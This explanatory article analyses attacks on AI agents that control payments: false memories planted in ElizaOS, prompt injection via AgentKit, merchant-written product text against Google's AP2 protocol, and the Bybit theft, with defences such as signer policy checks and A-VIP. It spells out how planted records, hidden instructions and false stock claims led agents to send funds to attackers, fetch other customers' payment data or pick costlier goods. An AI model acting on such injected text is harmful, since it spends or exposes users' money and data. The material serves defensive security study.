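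Researchers first tested an attack much like the one on Grok's wallet. They gave an agent an X account and an Ethereum wallet, then replied to one of its posts with a request for 0.001 ETH. The agent paid, on a test network and then with real ether. Marking the reply as untrusted data and telling the model not to obey such data stopped this attack. The defense failed when the wallet's owner had recently made a genuine transfer through another channel, because the model's history then contained a similar payment and the model treated the new request as another like it.

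ElizaOS stores the conversations of all its users, on all platforms, in one database and shows the model parts of that history during later tasks. The researchers used this to attack one user through another:

1. On the chat platform Discord, the attacker sends the agent a message containing an invented exchange about transfers, laid out like the agent's own records, and ends with a harmless question about flowers.
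2. The agent answers the question and saves the whole message.
3. On X, another user asks the agent to send ether to an address of his choice.
4. The agent retrieves the invented exchange along with the real history and sends the ether to the attacker.

The user asked for a payment of that size, so a spending limit that allows the payment won't stop the theft. An allowlist would, unless the attacker's address is on it. The researchers also redirected a transfer on a test network by writing a false entry directly into an agent's database, but an attacker would need access to the database to do this.

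Patlan and colleagues built a benchmark with simulated wallets, markets and votes to measure how often attacks using false memories succeed. They ran its main part, which has 135 multi-step tasks and 564 attacks, on GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. They tried a default system prompt, one that warned the model about suspicious memories, and one that told it to get the user's explicit confirmation before any transaction. The table pools the four models' results.

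| System prompt | Tasks completed without an attack | Attack success rate, all tasks | Transfers and staking | Trading | Votes and NFTs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Default | 87% | 85% | 90% | 86% | 82% |
| Security warning | 87% | 71% | 77% | 72% | 65% |
| Ask for confirmation | 35% | 49% | 29% | 45% | 70% |

Telling the agent to ask for confirmation cut the attack success rate more than the warning did, but GPT-4o-mini then completed only 2 of 78 trading tasks. That low number is probably due in part to the test, where an agent that stops to ask a question seems to get no answer. This would also make the agent look more secure than it is, since an agent that has stopped working can't send money to an attacker.

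About half of the attacks still succeeded because the confirmation was only a sentence in the model's instructions. The model decided whether it had to ask, and the false memory could influence that decision. One sample attack on voting claims that the user has already approved the action and needn't confirm it. The attacks on votes and NFTs were the most manipulative, and the confirmation prompt did worse against them than the plain warning. A wallet that sends its own request to the user's phone, and won't sign without a reply, doesn't depend on the model's judgment. Patlan and colleagues mention this option but regard it as a last resort, because people use these agents to avoid approving every step.

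Fine-tuning a model gave better results. Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, a small open model, was trained on 2,199 blockchain requests with false memories added and 3,000 ordinary ones. Its attack success rate fell from 85.1% to 1.7%, and it still completed 87.1% of tasks when nobody attacked it. However, the test covered only single-step tasks, and its attacks resembled the training examples. The 1.7% figure also comes from two successes in 121 attacks, so the true rate could be about 5%. An attacker who knows about the training can look for attacks it didn't cover.

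These results are from 2025, and the models tested have since been replaced by their developers. Current models resist ordinary prompt injection much better, but they may still follow false memories, which look like their own records rather than web pages. Claude Sonnet 3.7 already followed fewer than 2% of the ordinary injections in this benchmark, even though the researchers worded those more persuasively. It followed 55% of the false memories, averaged over the three system prompts.

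### Proposing and authorizing a payment

In both the theft from Grok's wallet and the ElizaOS attacks, the payment system accepted a model's text as proof that the owner wanted to pay. The remedy is to let text from a model or its memory propose payments but never authorize them. Authorization has to come from something an attacker can't produce by writing, such as the owner's approval in a separate wallet app. CryptoSlate similarly recommends that the assistant draft a transaction and a different wallet interface approve it.

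Under this rule, Bankr's bot could still have read Grok's reply and prepared the transfer, but an owner would have had to approve it. Nobody at xAI managed the wallet, so the tokens would have stayed there. An ElizaOS agent could still keep a record in its memory that its user pays a certain supplier every month, but the wallet would compare the payee's address with the one the user had entered herself. This requires software that tracks where an address came from. A record of past approvals would also have to be stored outside the model's memory, in a place where only the owner's actions can change it.

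Following the rule by approving every payment removes most of the convenience people use such agents for. Approving a class of payments in advance, such as anything up to $500 a day, meets the rule's wording but not its purpose, because the model's text still determines who gets paid.

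## Hardware-secured keys and the Bybit theft

Companies that sell wallets for AI agents promote protecting the signing key as a main safeguard, and Circle lists it first among the features of its agent wallet. This stops an attacker from copying the key, but an attacker who can influence what the key signs doesn't need a copy. In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit by deceiving the people authorized to sign into approving the wrong transaction. A deceived AI agent can misuse a well-protected key in much the same way.

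### Three ways to protect a key

A signing key is a large secret number. Anyone who copies it can sign payments from any computer, and on a blockchain those signatures are indistinguishable from the owner's. Some agents can access the key, so injected text could get them to reveal it. Mao and colleagues give the example of OpenClaw, an open-source framework in which the model either controls private keys directly or has delegated authority to sign.

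A secure element is a tamper-resistant chip like the one in a bank card. It generates the key internally and accepts only a short list of commands. One command makes the chip sign data, but none makes it output the key. A hardware wallet combines such a chip with a screen and buttons. Ledger, a French manufacturer, says the secure element in its devices drives the screen directly, so the owner can trust the details it shows even if she doesn't trust her computer. Most hardware wallets also give the owner a written recovery phrase, and anyone who finds that phrase can recreate the key.

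A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a protected area of an ordinary processor. The processor isolates the enclave's memory so that even the computer's operating system can't read it. An enclave can run much larger programs than a secure element, and its designers can make the key available only to one exact program. But researchers have extracted secrets from several enclave designs by measuring side effects such as timing, or by tampering with the hardware.

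Multi-party computation avoids storing the whole key anywhere. Two parties each hold a share, and together they compute a signature without revealing their shares to each other. Schnorr signatures, a relatively simple type, show how this can work. Let the shares be $x_1$ and $x_2$, so that the full key is $x = x_1 + x_2$. To sign a message $m$, each party picks a random number, $k_1$ or $k_2$, and publishes a value derived from it that doesn't reveal it. Both parties then compute the same number $e$, a hash (a short fingerprint) of the message, the public key and the published values. Each returns its part of the signature, and anyone can add the parts:

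$$s = (k_1 + e x_1) + (k_2 + e x_2) = k + e x, \qquad k = k_1 + k_2$$

All the sums are modulo a fixed large number. The result is the signature that someone with the full key would have produced, although nobody ever calculated $x$. Real protocols add steps to prevent one party from cheating, and Ethereum's usual signatures need a more complicated calculation.

Circle's agent wallet has two key shares and requires both for every signature. Circle can't move the money without the user's authorization. The agent never receives a share, but it can request a signature through Circle's command-line tool.

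All three designs make the key hard to copy, but they will sign whatever an authorized caller submits unless someone adds a check. In the equation, $m$ can be a payment to the importer's data provider or to a thief, and the calculation works either way.

### How the thieves emptied Bybit's wallet

Bybit kept a large reserve of ether in a cold wallet, one whose keys stay offline. The wallet was a smart contract from the software provider Safe, and it required signatures from three of six people, according to Curvegrid's *The ByBit Safe{Wallet} Hack* (2025). Bybit's staff reviewed transactions on Safe's website and signed them with hardware wallets.

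The thieves first deceived a Safe developer, took over his computer and stole temporary credentials for Safe's Amazon Web Services account, according to the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*. They used those credentials to alter a script on Safe's website. Finance Magnates' *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds* dates the change to 19 February, two days before the theft, and reports that investigators found the altered script in the browser caches of the three signers.

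The script behaved normally for Safe's other customers. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, worked through what it did when a Bybit signer approved a transfer:

1. It saved a copy of the real transaction.
2. It replaced the contents with a transaction the thieves had prepared.
3. It sent the replacement to the signer's wallet for signing.
4. It put the original contents back and attached the signature for the replacement.

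The thieves' transaction gave them control of the wallet without moving any money. Safe's wallet is a small program that runs a second, larger program, whose address is kept in the first slot of the wallet's storage. The transaction looked like a transfer of zero tokens, but it used a type of call that lets another contract's code change the wallet's storage. That code overwrote the first slot with the address of a program the thieves controlled, which let them withdraw everything. Curvegrid reports that they emptied the wallet within 13 blocks, or roughly two and a half minutes.

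The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to North Korea. Dawn's *North Korea using crypto, IT workers to dodge UN sanctions* reports that an international sanctions monitoring group puts the loss at $1.4 billion. The two figures probably differ because the same tokens were valued at different prices. Rivas and colleagues count 401,347 ETH among the stolen assets.

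Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, was the last to sign. CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis* reports that, by his account, the website's address was genuine and the page showed the correct destination. About thirty minutes after he signed, the company's chief financial officer phoned to tell him that all the ether was gone, according to *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025), a New York Times article reprinted in the Oman Observer.

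DL News reports that Sygnia, the security firm that investigated for Bybit, found no compromise of Bybit's own systems. Safe said the investigation had found no flaw in its smart contracts either. The wallet contract received three valid signatures and carried out the transaction they covered.

### What the signers' devices displayed

According to BlockSec (2026), the signers' Ledger devices received the replacement transaction while the website showed the original. The signers therefore had a chance to notice the switch on the device screens, but Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* reports that they approved the transaction without verifying its full details there.

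It is uncertain how much the signers could have read on their devices. Rivas and colleagues reconstructed the signing requests with a browser wallet and with a Trezor, another brand of hardware wallet. Devices that support EIP-712, a standard for signing messages with labelled fields, could have shown a different destination and a 1 instead of a 0 for the type of call. The contents of the call would still have appeared as a long string of hexadecimal digits. Devices without that support would have required blind signing, in which the owner approves data she can't read. Ledger itself says the contract change was invisible to the signer on the device.

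Even a careful signer might have accepted the value 1, because Bybit had used the same type of call for a legitimate transfer of another token on 14 January.

Software could have caught the mismatch more easily. If the script worked as Rivas and colleagues believe, Safe's servers stored the original transaction with a signature for a different one. The researchers found that the servers now reject a proposal whose signature doesn't match its contents.

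One remedy is to make transactions readable. Trail of Bits' *Implement EIP-7730 today* (2025) argues that signers need to see the amount, the destination and the type of operation, because otherwise they are trusting a computer that an attacker may control. Developers use the EIP-7730 format to describe how a wallet should display calls to their contracts.

The Wilson Center also recommends simulating transactions before signing and delaying large withdrawals. At Bybit, a simulation that listed only balance changes would have shown nothing unusual, because the thieves' transaction replaced the wallet's program without moving any money. A withdrawal delay enforced by that program would have disappeared with it. Both measures would have had to cover changes to the program as well as payments.

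### From deceived signers to deceived agents

An agent with access to a signer is in a similar position to Bybit's staff. It relies on information from others, and it sends transactions to a signer that can't check whether they make sense.

The Bybit thieves had more power than an attacker who only plants text, because they altered software in the payment path. The signers wanted a routine transfer and unknowingly signed something else, so a readable device screen might have prevented the theft. A prompt injection instead changes which payment the agent chooses. If the agent then checked the device screen, it would see the attacker's address and find nothing wrong, because it chose that address. A readable screen protects against prompt injection only if a person who knows the intended payment checks it.

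### The AgentKit disclosure

The security researcher x402warden reported in *Coinbase AgentKit Prompt Injection* (2026) that an agent built with Coinbase's AgentKit, a toolkit for giving agents wallets, would make payments on an attacker's instructions. The toolkit presents wallet operations to the model as tools, and in the tested configuration it executed whichever tool the model called without asking anyone to confirm. According to the report, an attacker could get the agent to send ether and to grant unlimited token approvals, which let a chosen party withdraw any amount of a token from the wallet until the owner revokes the approval. The agent could also reach tools for controlling other computers, according to the same report.

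The researcher ran the published test on 24 February 2026, 13 days after Coinbase launched its Agentic Wallets. The agent used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and a setup modelled on Coinbase's quickstart guide. After a single message, it sent 0.00005 ETH, half of the wallet's balance, to an address the researcher had chosen. The researcher repeated the transfer several times. It was made on Base Sepolia, a test network whose tokens have no real value.

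This evidence supports less than the full report claims. The published log shows a transfer but no token approval and no command to another computer. The researcher also sent the instruction as an ordinary user message. An agent is supposed to transfer money when its own user asks, so the test demonstrates a weakness only where strangers can write to the agent, as they could to Grok on X. The test doesn't show whether instructions hidden in a web page would have worked. x402warden says Coinbase privately received more evidence, including a video.

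According to x402warden, Coinbase validated the finding, paid $2,000 and rated the severity Medium, which the researcher considered too low. Coinbase doesn't seem to have published a statement or an advisory, so these details rest on the researcher's word. The report doesn't mention a fix, and the flaw had no number yet in the public vulnerability catalogue when the report appeared in April. The report gives the test transaction's identifier, so anyone can look it up.

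The researcher found one sign that Coinbase's developers knew of the risk. The toolkit's component for x402 payments warned about skipping confirmation, but the more powerful wallet components had no such warning. The report recommends human confirmation, lists of permitted actions and safer defaults. It doesn't recommend better key storage, which would have made no difference because the toolkit already had permission to request signatures and the attack didn't expose the key.

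### What remote attestation proves

Enclaves offer another protection, remote attestation, which lets someone check from a distance what program an enclave is running. The user's software sends the enclave a fresh random number, so that nobody can replay an old answer. The processor, which computed a hash of the program when loading it, signs the hash and the random number with a key that the manufacturer has certified. The user's software verifies the signature and compares the hash with the expected program's hash.

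A match shows that a genuine processor is running exactly that program, provided nobody has broken the enclave. It doesn't show that the program's input was trustworthy. If the importer's agent ran in an enclave, attestation could prove that she was using the published version. A seller's page could still deceive the agent without changing the program's hash, because the page is input. The enclave could add a hash of the page to its signed report. That would prove what the agent had read, which might help in a dispute, but it wouldn't prove that the page was true.

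Attestation would be more useful against an attack like the one on Bybit, where the thieves altered a program. Rivas and colleagues mention a related technique for websites, JavaScript pinning, in which the browser refuses a script whose hash doesn't match the one given in the web page that loads it. They think pinning would have stopped the theft if the thieves could alter only the script. Thieves who could also alter the page could have changed the expected hash.

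### What protecting the key achieves

Hardware protection still reduces losses a great deal. An attacker with a copy of the key can sign on his own computer, where the limits in the owner's wallet software don't apply. The owner can't revoke the copy, and with an ordinary blockchain account she may only be able to move the money to a new address before he takes it. An attacker who can only influence the agent needs the agent's access to the signer, which the owner can withdraw. Until she does, any spending limit the signer enforces still applies.

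Withdrawing access doesn't cancel signatures the agent has already obtained. *Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a signed blockchain transfer stays valid until its nonce, a number that works only once, is used. Until then, anyone can submit it. The Bybit thieves likewise submitted the three signatures themselves. After cutting off an agent, an owner should also cancel any unused signatures, for example by sending a harmless transaction with the same nonce.

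### A policy check beside the key

The hardware can also limit what the agent signs if a policy check runs beside the key. An enclave can hold the key and the check in one program, so no request reaches the key without passing the check. With a split key, a party that holds one share can run the check and withhold its part of the signature if a request fails. A secure element has less memory and computing power than an enclave, so it suits simpler rules.

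The check is much weaker elsewhere. If it runs inside the agent's software, the agent may be able to bypass it by calling the signer directly, and if it runs after signing, it may come too late. Rivas and colleagues suggest that an internal service comparing transactions with fixed policies might have prevented the Bybit theft. But Safe's contract accepts valid signatures no matter who submits them, so the service would have had to act before the third signer signed.

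Even a check in the right place has to decode the exact data the key will sign, because a summary from the agent could be wrong, and reject anything it can't decode. The running total of past spending also has to be saved across restarts. An enclave normally loses the contents of its memory when it restarts, so a badly designed signer could begin again with a full allowance.

Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle to checking requests before a wallet signs them. You et al. built a checker for wallets that assumes an attacker may control the agent. In two test checkouts on their own machines, it allowed the approved payments and refused requests outside the user's mandate before the wallet signed. The median decision took at most 12 microseconds for each type of signed object they tested.

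### One payment and two signers

In the earlier example, a misleading page got the importer's agent to pay $180 for worthless data. Suppose the agent asks a signer in an enclave to sign a transfer of 180 USDC to the stranger's address. A signer without a policy check confirms that the request came from the importer's agent and signs it. The stranger receives the money even though the key never left the enclave.

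A signer with a check first decodes the transaction. The amount is below her daily cap of 500 USDC, but the stranger's address isn't on her list of approved payees, so the signer refuses and records the attempt. The table shows how the two signers handle this request and three others, assuming the check covers every payee and every contract that a transaction calls.

| Request from the manipulated agent | Signer without a check | Signer that checks payee and amount |
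|---|---|---|
| 180 USDC to a stranger | Signs | Refuses because the payee isn't on the list |
| 20,000 USDC to an approved provider | Signs | Refuses because the amount exceeds the cap |
| A call that moves no money but replaces the wallet's program, as at Bybit | Signs | Refuses because the contract isn't on the list |
| 180 USDC to an approved provider for data the importer doesn't need | Signs | Signs |

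A spending cap alone would have allowed the Bybit transaction, because its amount was zero. The list of approved contracts stops it.

The list also blocks honest sellers the importer hasn't approved yet. The signer could send those payments to her for approval on a device the agent can't control, but she would still have to judge whether the seller's data was worth buying.

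## Signed mandates for purchases the user did not request

A signer that checks only payees and amounts can't distinguish data the importer requested from data she doesn't need. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google published in September 2025, lets the user sign a mandate for each task, stating what the agent may buy. Researchers have since shown that a seller can use its product descriptions to change what the agent buys without invalidating any signature.

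### Who signs which mandate

Version 0.2 of AP2, released in April 2026, has two kinds of mandate. A checkout mandate shows the merchant what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate shows the payment companies what the agent may pay. Each kind has an open form, which sets limits, and a closed form, which authorizes one exact purchase.

The specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, defines five roles. The shopping agent finds products and fills the cart. The merchant sells them, and its payment processor collects the money. The credential provider, in practice a wallet, holds the user's payment methods. The trusted surface is a screen that shows the user a mandate and records her approval. The trusted surface must not use a language model, but the protocol's designers expect the shopping agent to use one. A single company can fill several roles.

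When the user is present, a purchase works like this:

1. The agent fills a cart, and the merchant signs a checkout that lists the items and prices.
2. The agent drafts the two closed mandates and sends them to the trusted surface.
3. The user approves them, for example with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs both with her key.
4. The credential provider verifies the payment mandate and issues a payment token.
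5. The merchant verifies the checkout mandate, and its processor collects the payment.

In a variant of step 3, the company that provides the agent signs with its own key. The signature then proves only that this company vouches for the user's approval.

A user who wants the agent to buy something while she is away first signs open mandates containing her limits and the agent's public key. When the agent finds a suitable purchase, it signs the closed mandates with its own key and submits them with the open ones. An example mandate in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* lets the agent buy one pair of women's gold sneakers from one shop and expires after an hour. The agent uses it after 19 seconds to buy the sneakers for $199.

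Both closed mandates include a hash of the merchant's signed checkout, so nobody can attach the payment to a different cart. A closed mandate that relies on an open mandate also includes a hash of the open mandate.

| Mandate in version 0.2 | Who signs | What it binds | Closest older name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open checkout | The user, in advance | Permitted merchants, products and quantities, and the agent's key | Intent mandate |
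| Open payment | The user, in advance | Permitted payees, amounts and payment methods, and the agent's key | Intent mandate |
| Closed checkout | The user if present, otherwise the agent | One checkout signed by the merchant | Cart mandate |
| Closed payment | The user if present, otherwise the agent | The amount, payee and payment method for that checkout | Payment mandate |

Much of the research still uses the older names, which don't correspond exactly to the newer ones. In the first version, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Secure Use of the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)*, an intent mandate held the user's limits, such as a category and a budget, and the cart mandate included the merchant's signature. In version 0.2, the merchant signs a separate checkout object.

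### How AP2 tries to limit a manipulated agent

AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* calls preventing prompt injection infeasible and tells developers to treat every language model and agent as a potential attacker. If injected text gets an agent to choose a bad product, AP2 relies on the limits in the open mandate, called constraints, to keep the worst-case harm "strictly bounded".

An open checkout mandate can restrict the merchants and list acceptable products and quantities. An open payment mandate can restrict the payees, payment methods, dates and amount, and can set a total budget for repeated purchases. Together, these constraints define which purchases are permitted for one task. If the importer allows up to $150 for shoes from one shop and the agent can use the mandate only once, a manipulated agent can lose her at most $150.

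AP2's protection against repeated use of a mandate is weaker than its other checks. The designers tell the shopping agent not to sign a second purchase under the same open mandate until it has a receipt rejecting the first. Credential providers and card networks may refuse overlapping purchases but don't have to. The spending limit therefore depends partly on the agent, which the designers count as a potential attacker. They want developers to protect the receipts from the model, so they probably expect ordinary code in the agent to enforce the rule. If that code failed and the wallet kept no record, ten orders under the importer's mandate would cost her $1,500.

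### Three attacks through product descriptions

Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026), in *Whispers of Wealth*, ran an early test of prompt injection against AP2. They built a shopping agent with Gemini 2.5 Flash and asked it ten times for basketball shoes. Without an attack, it never put an irrelevant product first, but when one product's description contained a hidden instruction, it put that product first all ten times. In a separate attack, a malicious user obtained other customers' data in two of ten attempts.

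Ten trials are too few to establish a precise rate. If all ten succeed, the true rate could still be as low as 72% (at 95% confidence), and if two succeed, it could be anywhere from 6% to 51%. The first attack also changed only a ranking, and a user might notice the change before she approves the cart.

*Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) tests three attacks on Google's published sample AP2 system. It assumes that the user is honest and that the attacker is a merchant who can write anything in his product descriptions.

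The first attack, Vault Whisper, gets the agent to fetch another customer's payment method. The sample wallet has a function that takes an email address and returns a description of that person's card, such as its brand and last four digits. The merchant's text includes an instruction to look up another customer's email address as well as the user's. Because the description omits the full card number, the attack mainly breaches that customer's privacy, unless the wallet also lets the agent pay with the card.

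The second attack, Branded Whisper, alters the cart. The merchant's text contains instructions for the agent to raise a price, add an item, favour or demote a product, or send the payment to another account.

The third, Selection Whisper, contains no instruction. The merchant lists two suitable products and falsely claims, for example, that the cheaper one has been discontinued and the more expensive one has replaced it. The agent then picks the expensive one.

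| Attack | Model | Scenarios | Attack success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fetching another user's payment method | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 50 | 90% | 78.6–95.7% |
| Altering the cart | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 50 | 56% | 42.3–68.8% |
| False product claim | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 90 | 73.3% | 63.4–81.4% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is the default in Google's sample agents, and 3.1 Flash-Lite is its successor. The false claim worked only 23.3% of the time on 2.5 Flash-Lite, so the table is not a ranking of the attacks by strength.

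The first two rates in the table also come from the last of three rounds, over which Louck and colleagues rewrote the attack texts. Success rose from 32% to 60% to 90% for the lookup attack and from 14% to 34% to 56% for the cart attack, with the same model throughout. A first attempt would probably do much worse than the table's rates, but a merchant can run the public sample agent himself and refine his text in the same way.

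### Why a false product claim is hardest to stop

Developers can train a model to ignore commands in a product description, which helps against the lookup and cart attacks. This training doesn't address a false claim that a product is out of stock, because the claim isn't a command and the agent needs stock information to shop properly. A filter can't recognize the lie from the text either, because an honest merchant would write the same sentence if the product really were out of stock.

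The resulting cart doesn't reveal the lie either, because it contains a real product at the listed price from the merchant who listed it. The signed records don't show why the agent rejected the cheaper product.

The false claim worked on all seventeen Google models that Louck and colleagues tested, at rates from 23.3% to 73.3%. More capable models were not reliably safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the promoted product in 61.9% of its replies, and a preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 67.1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro seemed immune at first because a length limit cut off its replies before it named a product.

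In tests of two models from other companies, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fell for the claim 41.1% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 fell for it 1.2% of the time. The Opus 5 figure is consistent with one failure in about 80 complete replies, and the true rate could be as high as 6.5%. Opus 5 often checked availability with the merchant, declined to recommend the unfamiliar brand or suggested a third product. A model can therefore learn to verify a stock claim before acting on it.

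Louck and colleagues conclude that a purchaser can't buy resistance, because neither price nor vendor predicts it. This is too strong for an individual user, who can choose Opus 5, but it holds for Google, which owns a protocol and can't dictate which model every other company uses. The 1.2% was also measured on a fixed set of texts, and a merchant who kept rewriting his claim against Opus 5 might do better.

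A further set of scenarios used factual claims that favour one product, for comparison with instructions to promote a product. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed an instruction in 7 of 90 scenarios (8%) and acted on a factual claim in 9 of 32 (28%). The two sets of scenarios differed, so the comparison is only suggestive. Across 27 models from several companies, the factual claims worked 71.8% of the time.

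The weakness also appears outside AP2. On two other systems for agents, the false claim changed the choice in 30 of 30 and 29 of 30 trials, and the agents never picked the expensive product without it. Google's consumer assistant rejected the researchers' strongest version in all eight trials when they pasted it into the chat, but it recommended the more expensive product in all twelve trials when it fetched the same text from a web page. It never did so when the page lacked the claim. The samples are small, but the difference between pasted and fetched text is large, and shopping agents get their product data by fetching it.

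### What the constraints stop

Google's sample code includes two shopping agents. The agent for purchases made while the user is present leaves the list of constraints empty, and AP2's software reports no violation when it checks an empty list. The agent for purchases made while the user is absent sets a list of payees and an amount range. Louck and colleagues attacked the user-present agent, and they argue that the code developers are likely to copy lacks the protection AP2 promises.

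That criticism is only partly fair. When the user is present, AP2 relies on her approval of the final cart, which would show her the shoes and their price but not that the cheaper pair is still in stock. If she trusts the agent to have compared the products, her approval adds little protection against a false claim.

The constraints do not cover the lookup attack. The sample agent asks for payment methods before there is a cart, so no mandate exists yet for the wallet to check the request against.

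To test the constraints themselves, the researchers ran the second agent's two checks on purchases that their attacks had corrupted on 27 models. They did not attack the second agent directly.

| Corrupted purchase | Cases | List of payees | Amount ceiling |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Payment redirected to another account | 634 | Stops all | Not needed |
| Price raised above the listed price | 534 | No help | Stops all if set at the price requested |
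| Item added without raising the total | 597 | No help | Stops none |
| More expensive product chosen | 567 | No help | Stops all if tight, but not if generous |

How well the ceiling works depends on how tightly the user sets it. In the price attack, the merchant charged $401.35 for a product listed at $349, or 15% more. A ceiling of $349 would block that charge, but a user who allowed an extra 20% for tax and shipping would have signed a ceiling of $418.80, which would let it through.

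AP2 can also constrain which items the agent buys, but this test didn't include that constraint. The user lists acceptable product numbers and a quantity, and any extra item violates the constraint, so it should block the added items. It should also stop the false claim from working if the user lists only the cheaper product, but then she has already made the choice she wanted to delegate.

The item rule is also weak because AP2 makes the merchant responsible for checking it. The credential provider checks the payment mandate, which contains the amount and payee but not the products. In all three attacks the merchant is the attacker, so he can skip a check that would reject his own sale. After paying, a user who notices the problem could still use the signed mandate in a dispute, where someone else can compare the purchase with the items she allowed.

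### How a merchant can widen the limits

The constraints also have to be correct from the start, and the shopping agent drafts them. Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond the Mandate* how a merchant could influence that draft. They found no complete public AP2 system to test, so they built their own.

In one scenario, a user asks for a camera for no more than $50 and will be away when the agent buys it. A second agent compares the draft mandates with her request and should raise an alarm if they differ. However, a software update has changed this agent's prompt so that it accepts differences that seem justified. The attack then works in four steps:

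1. The merchant's terms claim that a $50 purchase may need authorization for up to $80.
2. The merchant's price tool returns a range of $50 to $80 and names no payee, and the shopping agent copies this into the open payment mandate.
3. The checking agent accepts the merchant's explanation. The trusted surface shows the $80 ceiling and the missing payee restriction as ordinary room for checkout costs, and the user approves.
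4. The merchant charges $80 for the camera.

The final payment complies with the signed limits but is $30 more than the user asked for. This attack is less likely to succeed than a false stock claim, because it requires both the faulty update and a user who approves $80 after asking for $50. It shows that a constraint protects the user only if she supplies its numbers.

Aviv and colleagues recommend that ordinary code compare the draft with the user's limit. A merchant's text could supply a price, but it could not be grounds for raising the limit or omitting a restriction. The trusted surface would display the maximum, state plainly if the mandate allows any payee, and refuse to sign a maximum above the user's limit. The software must get her original $50 limit from a source the model can't rewrite, such as a field she fills in herself.

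Another of their attacks needs no false claim about a product. Several companies' agents and a credential provider share one set of tools, and a competing merchant adds a price tool with nearly the same name as the real one. Some requests reach the merchant's tool, which returns correct prices but records the transaction numbers. The merchant then uses the number of an active transaction to call functions reserved for the wallet's role. The wallet accepts these calls because it checks the connection but not who is calling. The remedy is to let only a designated server answer each tool call and to require the caller to sign the call.

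Marketplaces also weaken the payee list. The mandate may name only the marketplace, while one of its many sellers sets the price and supplies the goods. A list that allows the marketplace then allows all those sellers.

The catalogue contains 48 threats, eight of which the researchers rate as high risk. The rating averages a standard severity score and the sum of ten factors specific to agents, then reduces the result slightly because nobody has seen the attacks in real use. For misleading text that reaches the agent before signing, the calculation is

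$$0.97 \times \frac{8.3 + 6.5}{2} \approx 7.2$$

and a high rating starts at 7.0. If the researchers had scored one of the ten factors half a point lower, the result would have been 6.9, a medium rating. The demonstrations are therefore more informative than the count of eight.

### A-VIP's three checks

Louck and colleagues propose a defence called A-VIP, with a separate check for each of their attacks. Its main checks compare records and numbers rather than judge whether a merchant's text is malicious. By contrast, designs such as CaMeL control how untrusted text can affect the agent's tool calls.

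The first check removes the email address from the wallet lookup:

1. The agent sends the wallet its session number, a hash of the cart and the merchant's identity.
2. The wallet finds the user from her login and returns a single-use token that reveals nothing about her account.
3. The agent passes the token to the merchant's payment processor, which submits it to the wallet with the signed cart.
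4. The wallet releases the payment method only if the token is unused and less than five minutes old, and the merchant and cart match.

The agent can no longer name another customer, whatever instructions a product description contains. The researchers used a program called a model checker to verify these rules in every state of a small simulated system with three users and three merchants. This supports the design but doesn't prove that a real wallet implements it correctly. They acknowledge that a simpler fix would stop the leak: the wallet could refuse lookups for anyone but the logged-in user. The token adds protection against reuse with another cart or merchant, but wallets and payment processors would both have to change their software. Merchants that haven't switched would remain exposed.

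The second check compares the cart with the merchant's listing. When the merchant displays products, the software saves each product's number, price and currency. It accepts the cart only if every item and price matches that record, the quantity doesn't exceed the user's request, and the total equals the sum of the line items. The payee must be the merchant who displayed the product. Other rules reject reused mandates and a second signed cart under the same approval.

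These rules rejected all seven kinds of altered cart the researchers tried, and the comparison took a median of 0.04 milliseconds. The claim of zero false alarms is based mostly on the logic of the rules, not on a trial with real shops. The rules accept tax and shipping only as separate lines that the merchant displayed or the user authorized, so they could reject honest orders at a shop that first mentions a fee at checkout.

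The saved record must also come from ordinary code that reads the merchant's data directly. If the model wrote the record, the merchant's text could corrupt both it and the cart. Louck and colleagues assume the shopping agent is honest, whereas AP2's designers treat it as a potential attacker.

Neither check stops purchases caused by a false claim about stock. Both accepted all 68 carts that the claim produced on two models, because each cart contained a listed product at its listed price.

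The third check therefore prompts the user to confirm any product more expensive than the cheapest one in the catalogue that meets her request, unless she has stated a budget. It would have prompted for confirmation on all 68 carts. The researchers also tried 24 honest requests for which the more expensive product was the right choice. The check prompted for confirmation on all 16 without a budget and none of the 8 with one.

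The paper states that a budget removes the unnecessary questions without reducing protection. But under the paper's own rule, a budget also removes the necessary questions, so the attack succeeds without the user being asked whenever the promoted product fits the budget. The result of 68 out of 68 applies only to requests without a budget.

As a secondary measure, A-VIP scans merchants' text for suspicious instructions. The scanner wrongly blocked 12% of 50 difficult but harmless test texts. When language models could see its verdicts and rewrite the attack texts, 79% of the cart instructions and 17% of the lookup instructions got past it. Including the scan, A-VIP adds about 20 milliseconds to a typical purchase, far less than a single call to a language model takes.

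### One shoe purchase through all three checks

Suppose the importer asks her agent for size 10 running shoes and states no budget. A shop lists a basic pair at $90 and a premium pair at $140, and both meet her request. The shop's owner tries all three attacks.

First, the agent reads a product description containing an instruction to look up another customer's card. It may try to follow the instruction, but the new lookup accepts only a session number. The wallet finds the importer's account from her login and issues a token for her purchase.

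Next, the shop's text gets the agent to put the basic pair in the cart with a $15 pair of insoles that the shop never displayed, for a total of $105. The second check rejects the cart because the insoles aren't in the saved listing. It would also reject the basic pair alone at $103.50, because the saved price is $90.

Finally, the shop claims that the basic pair has been discontinued, and the agent chooses the premium pair. The cart contains one listed product at $140, so the second check accepts it. The third check finds the basic pair at $90 and prompts the importer to approve or refuse the extra $50. The attack fails if she refuses, but she might agree if the request repeats the shop's claim that the basic pair is unavailable. Louck and colleagues didn't test how people respond to these requests.

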